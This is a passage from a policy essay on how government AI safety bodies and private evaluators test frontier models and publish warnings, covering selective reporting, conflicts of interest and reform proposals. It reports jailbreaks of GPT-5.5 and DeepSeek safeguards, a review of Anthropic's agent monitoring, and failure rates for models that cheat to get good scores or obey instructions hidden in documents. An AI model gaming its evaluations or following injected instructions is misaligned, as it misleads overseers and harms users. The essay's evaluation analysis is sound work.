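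A developer can also change the product after a bad test result. AISI's testers took six hours to find a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked for many harmful requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version before release, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A warning at that point would have described safeguards that OpenAI said it had replaced. AISI could have been right about the version it tested without knowing whether the released version put the public at risk.

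The third condition is easier to overlook. Suppose again that 5 of 100 models are dangerous, and a test flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the others. If a body announces one test in advance and reports the result either way, a model that fails has about a 30% chance of being dangerous. Now suppose the body quietly runs ten such tests on each model and publishes only a failure, leaving out any passes. If the tests make their mistakes independently, a harmless model has a 65% chance of failing at least one. The published result is true, but a reader who knew about the other nine tests, and not their results, should put the chance that the model is dangerous at only about 7%.

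Publishing results only with the developer's consent distorts them in the other direction, making models look better than they are. Suppose a body completes 100 tests, and half the results are bad. Developers agree to release all 50 good results but only 10 of the bad ones. Readers see 60 results and conclude that five in six models pass, when only half do.

The body could partly fix this by publishing a list of every test it has completed. Readers would notice the 40 missing results and suspect they were bad, so developers would gain less by refusing consent. The White House's framework prevents this inference because companies don't even have to disclose that they took part.

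### A government that also promotes its AI industry

The US centre's report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek shows how promotion can make a sound finding less credible. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. The same announcement quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs the centre, as saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

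The 94% figure may well be right, and anyone with the skill could check it, because DeepSeek's models are free to download. But Lutnick was also promoting DeepSeek's competitors, and the president's AI plan specifically directed the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese models. A customer comparing an American model with a Chinese one could not assume that the centre would have publicised the opposite result as prominently.

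A government that promotes its own AI companies can still be believable when it criticises them, since it has a reason not to. A bad result about an American model would be more convincing from Washington than from Beijing. That advantage disappears if the government is also feuding with the company. Hindustan Times reported that when the White House removed the centre's director in April 2026, some officials thought the reason was the White House's feud with Anthropic, his former employer. After that, a warning about Claude could have looked like retaliation even if the centre's staff had done honest work.

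Britain's conflict of interest is different because AISI mostly tests other countries' models. AISI has less reason to protect American companies' sales, but it needs their cooperation. British ministers also want AI companies to invest in Britain. Transformer noted that AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. That probably helps ministers hear bad news, but makes it harder for AISI to show that politics doesn't affect what it publishes.

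### Proposals and objections

Several groups have proposed rules to make findings more credible. Most had private auditors or evaluators in mind, but a government body could adopt much of what they suggest.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that independent evaluators work inside a developer's offices and publish a detailed report at least every three months. Publishing on fixed dates makes it harder to hide a bad result, or to accuse the evaluators of timing it to hurt the company. But a model launched the day after one report could be on sale for nearly three months before the next. For tests of a particular model, the launch date would be a better deadline.

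If a body announces beforehand which score will trigger a warning, it cannot apply a lower threshold to a company it dislikes. Developers' own safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). A developer could train its model to score just below a published threshold, but the body could make this harder by keeping the test questions secret. It would also have to update the threshold regularly, because abilities that are alarming now may be ordinary within months.

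A developer should have a short time to see a warning and reply before it is published. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* would also let a developer remove sensitive details, but the evaluator would have to disclose whether the removals affected the conclusions. The reply period should be short partly because a developer could use it to prepare a publicity campaign or go to court.

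CPSC can shorten its notice period in the interest of public safety, and a body that issues warnings about AI models could reasonably have a similar emergency power. But officials are most likely to make mistakes when they are in a hurry, and they may come to treat every case as an emergency. To limit both risks, the body could publish its reasons each time it shortens the notice period and have an outsider review them afterwards.

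Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. This suits AI models, but a developer could make a trivial update and claim that a warning had expired. It would be safer to mark the warning as out of date, rather than let it lapse, until the issuing body has tested the new version.

A body that issues warnings about AI models is more independent if the officials who promote the industry cannot suppress its findings or fire its director over them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under Trump's June order, the NSA's director both sets the secret standard for powerful models and decides which models meet it. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors, since their contracts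 keep them from depending on developers' money. But the Defense Department oversees the NSA and sponsors several of these centres, so they would be much more independent of the developers than of the government. A body that reported to the legislature would be better protected from the president but still exposed to political pressure.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that the developer name a senior employee to handle the findings, then publish which recommendations it accepts and how it will carry them out. Serious unresolved problems would go to the board, and eventually to the government. A company could meet the publication requirement with vague promises, but evasion would be easier to spot if it had to answer each finding with either a specific change and a date or an explicit refusal.

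The objection to the whole package is that developers would stop volunteering access, so a body with the right to publish everything it learned might have no information to publish.

The risk is smaller if developers face similar terms everywhere. Brundage and colleagues suggest making independent audits a condition of government contracts. An Illinois law already requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have also committed to letting independent evaluators work inside their companies. In an earlier trial of that approach, one METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The visit helped Anthropic, so access does not depend entirely on the evaluator keeping quiet. But a developer that welcomes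 help with its monitoring may still refuse a tester whose findings could embarrass it just before a launch.

### Evaluators outside government

Private evaluators can avoid this problem by testing released models, for which they need only an ordinary account or a download. In December 2026 the AI safety startup Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 tests. iAfrica reported some of the results:

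| Test | Model | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating to get a good score | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| | xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| | Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| Obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document or other content | Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% |
| | Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% |

The cheating test used only 25 scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, so a single scenario could explain the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic, though not the gap between either company and Google. But Google also made the model that did best against hidden instructions, so a customer should look at the test that matters for its own work instead of asking which company is safest.

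Gray Swan named American companies, ranked them against each other, and published good results alongside bad ones, which the American centre had largely stopped doing by then. It did not need to protect diplomatic relations or wait for a White House office to approve the text. Officials would also face First Amendment limits if they tried to silence it.

Gray Swan also has conflicts of interest. Its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. It also sells software that blocks harmful requests and answers, so alarming results could help its sales. The company says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings. The results offer some support for this, since two of its clients, xAI and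 Google, did badly on cheating, and Nvidia's model did worst against hidden instructions even though Nvidia helped develop 12 of the new tests. OpenAI's first place on cheating is harder to judge, and another evaluator should repeat that test.

Several organisations track the safety of AI models from different companies. In late 2025, the dashboard described in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* showed that Google's Gemini 3 Pro led on most tests of ability but trailed other leading models on safety. Concordia AI's platform in China tracks 15 developers from several countries, including OpenAI and DeepSeek, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. The non-profit FAR.AI ranks the strength of developers' safeguards and suggests in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that governments require a minimum standard when they buy models.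 If an American tracker and a Chinese one reached the same conclusion about a model, readers could worry less that either was favouring its own country's companies.

These groups usually lack the advantages that make a government tester valuable. A public tracker generally has to wait until a model is on sale, when it is too late to delay its release. It seldom gets a version without safeguards, and it has no access to secret intelligence about attackers. A developer can also sue it for libel, while federal officials are generally immune.

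The two kinds of evaluator could make up for some of each other's weaknesses. A government body could repeat a tracker's test on a released model and announce whether it got the same result, without needing an access agreement or revealing trade secrets. Customers would have a result from an evaluator that is free to publish, and a check on it from one that doesn't depend on developers for income.
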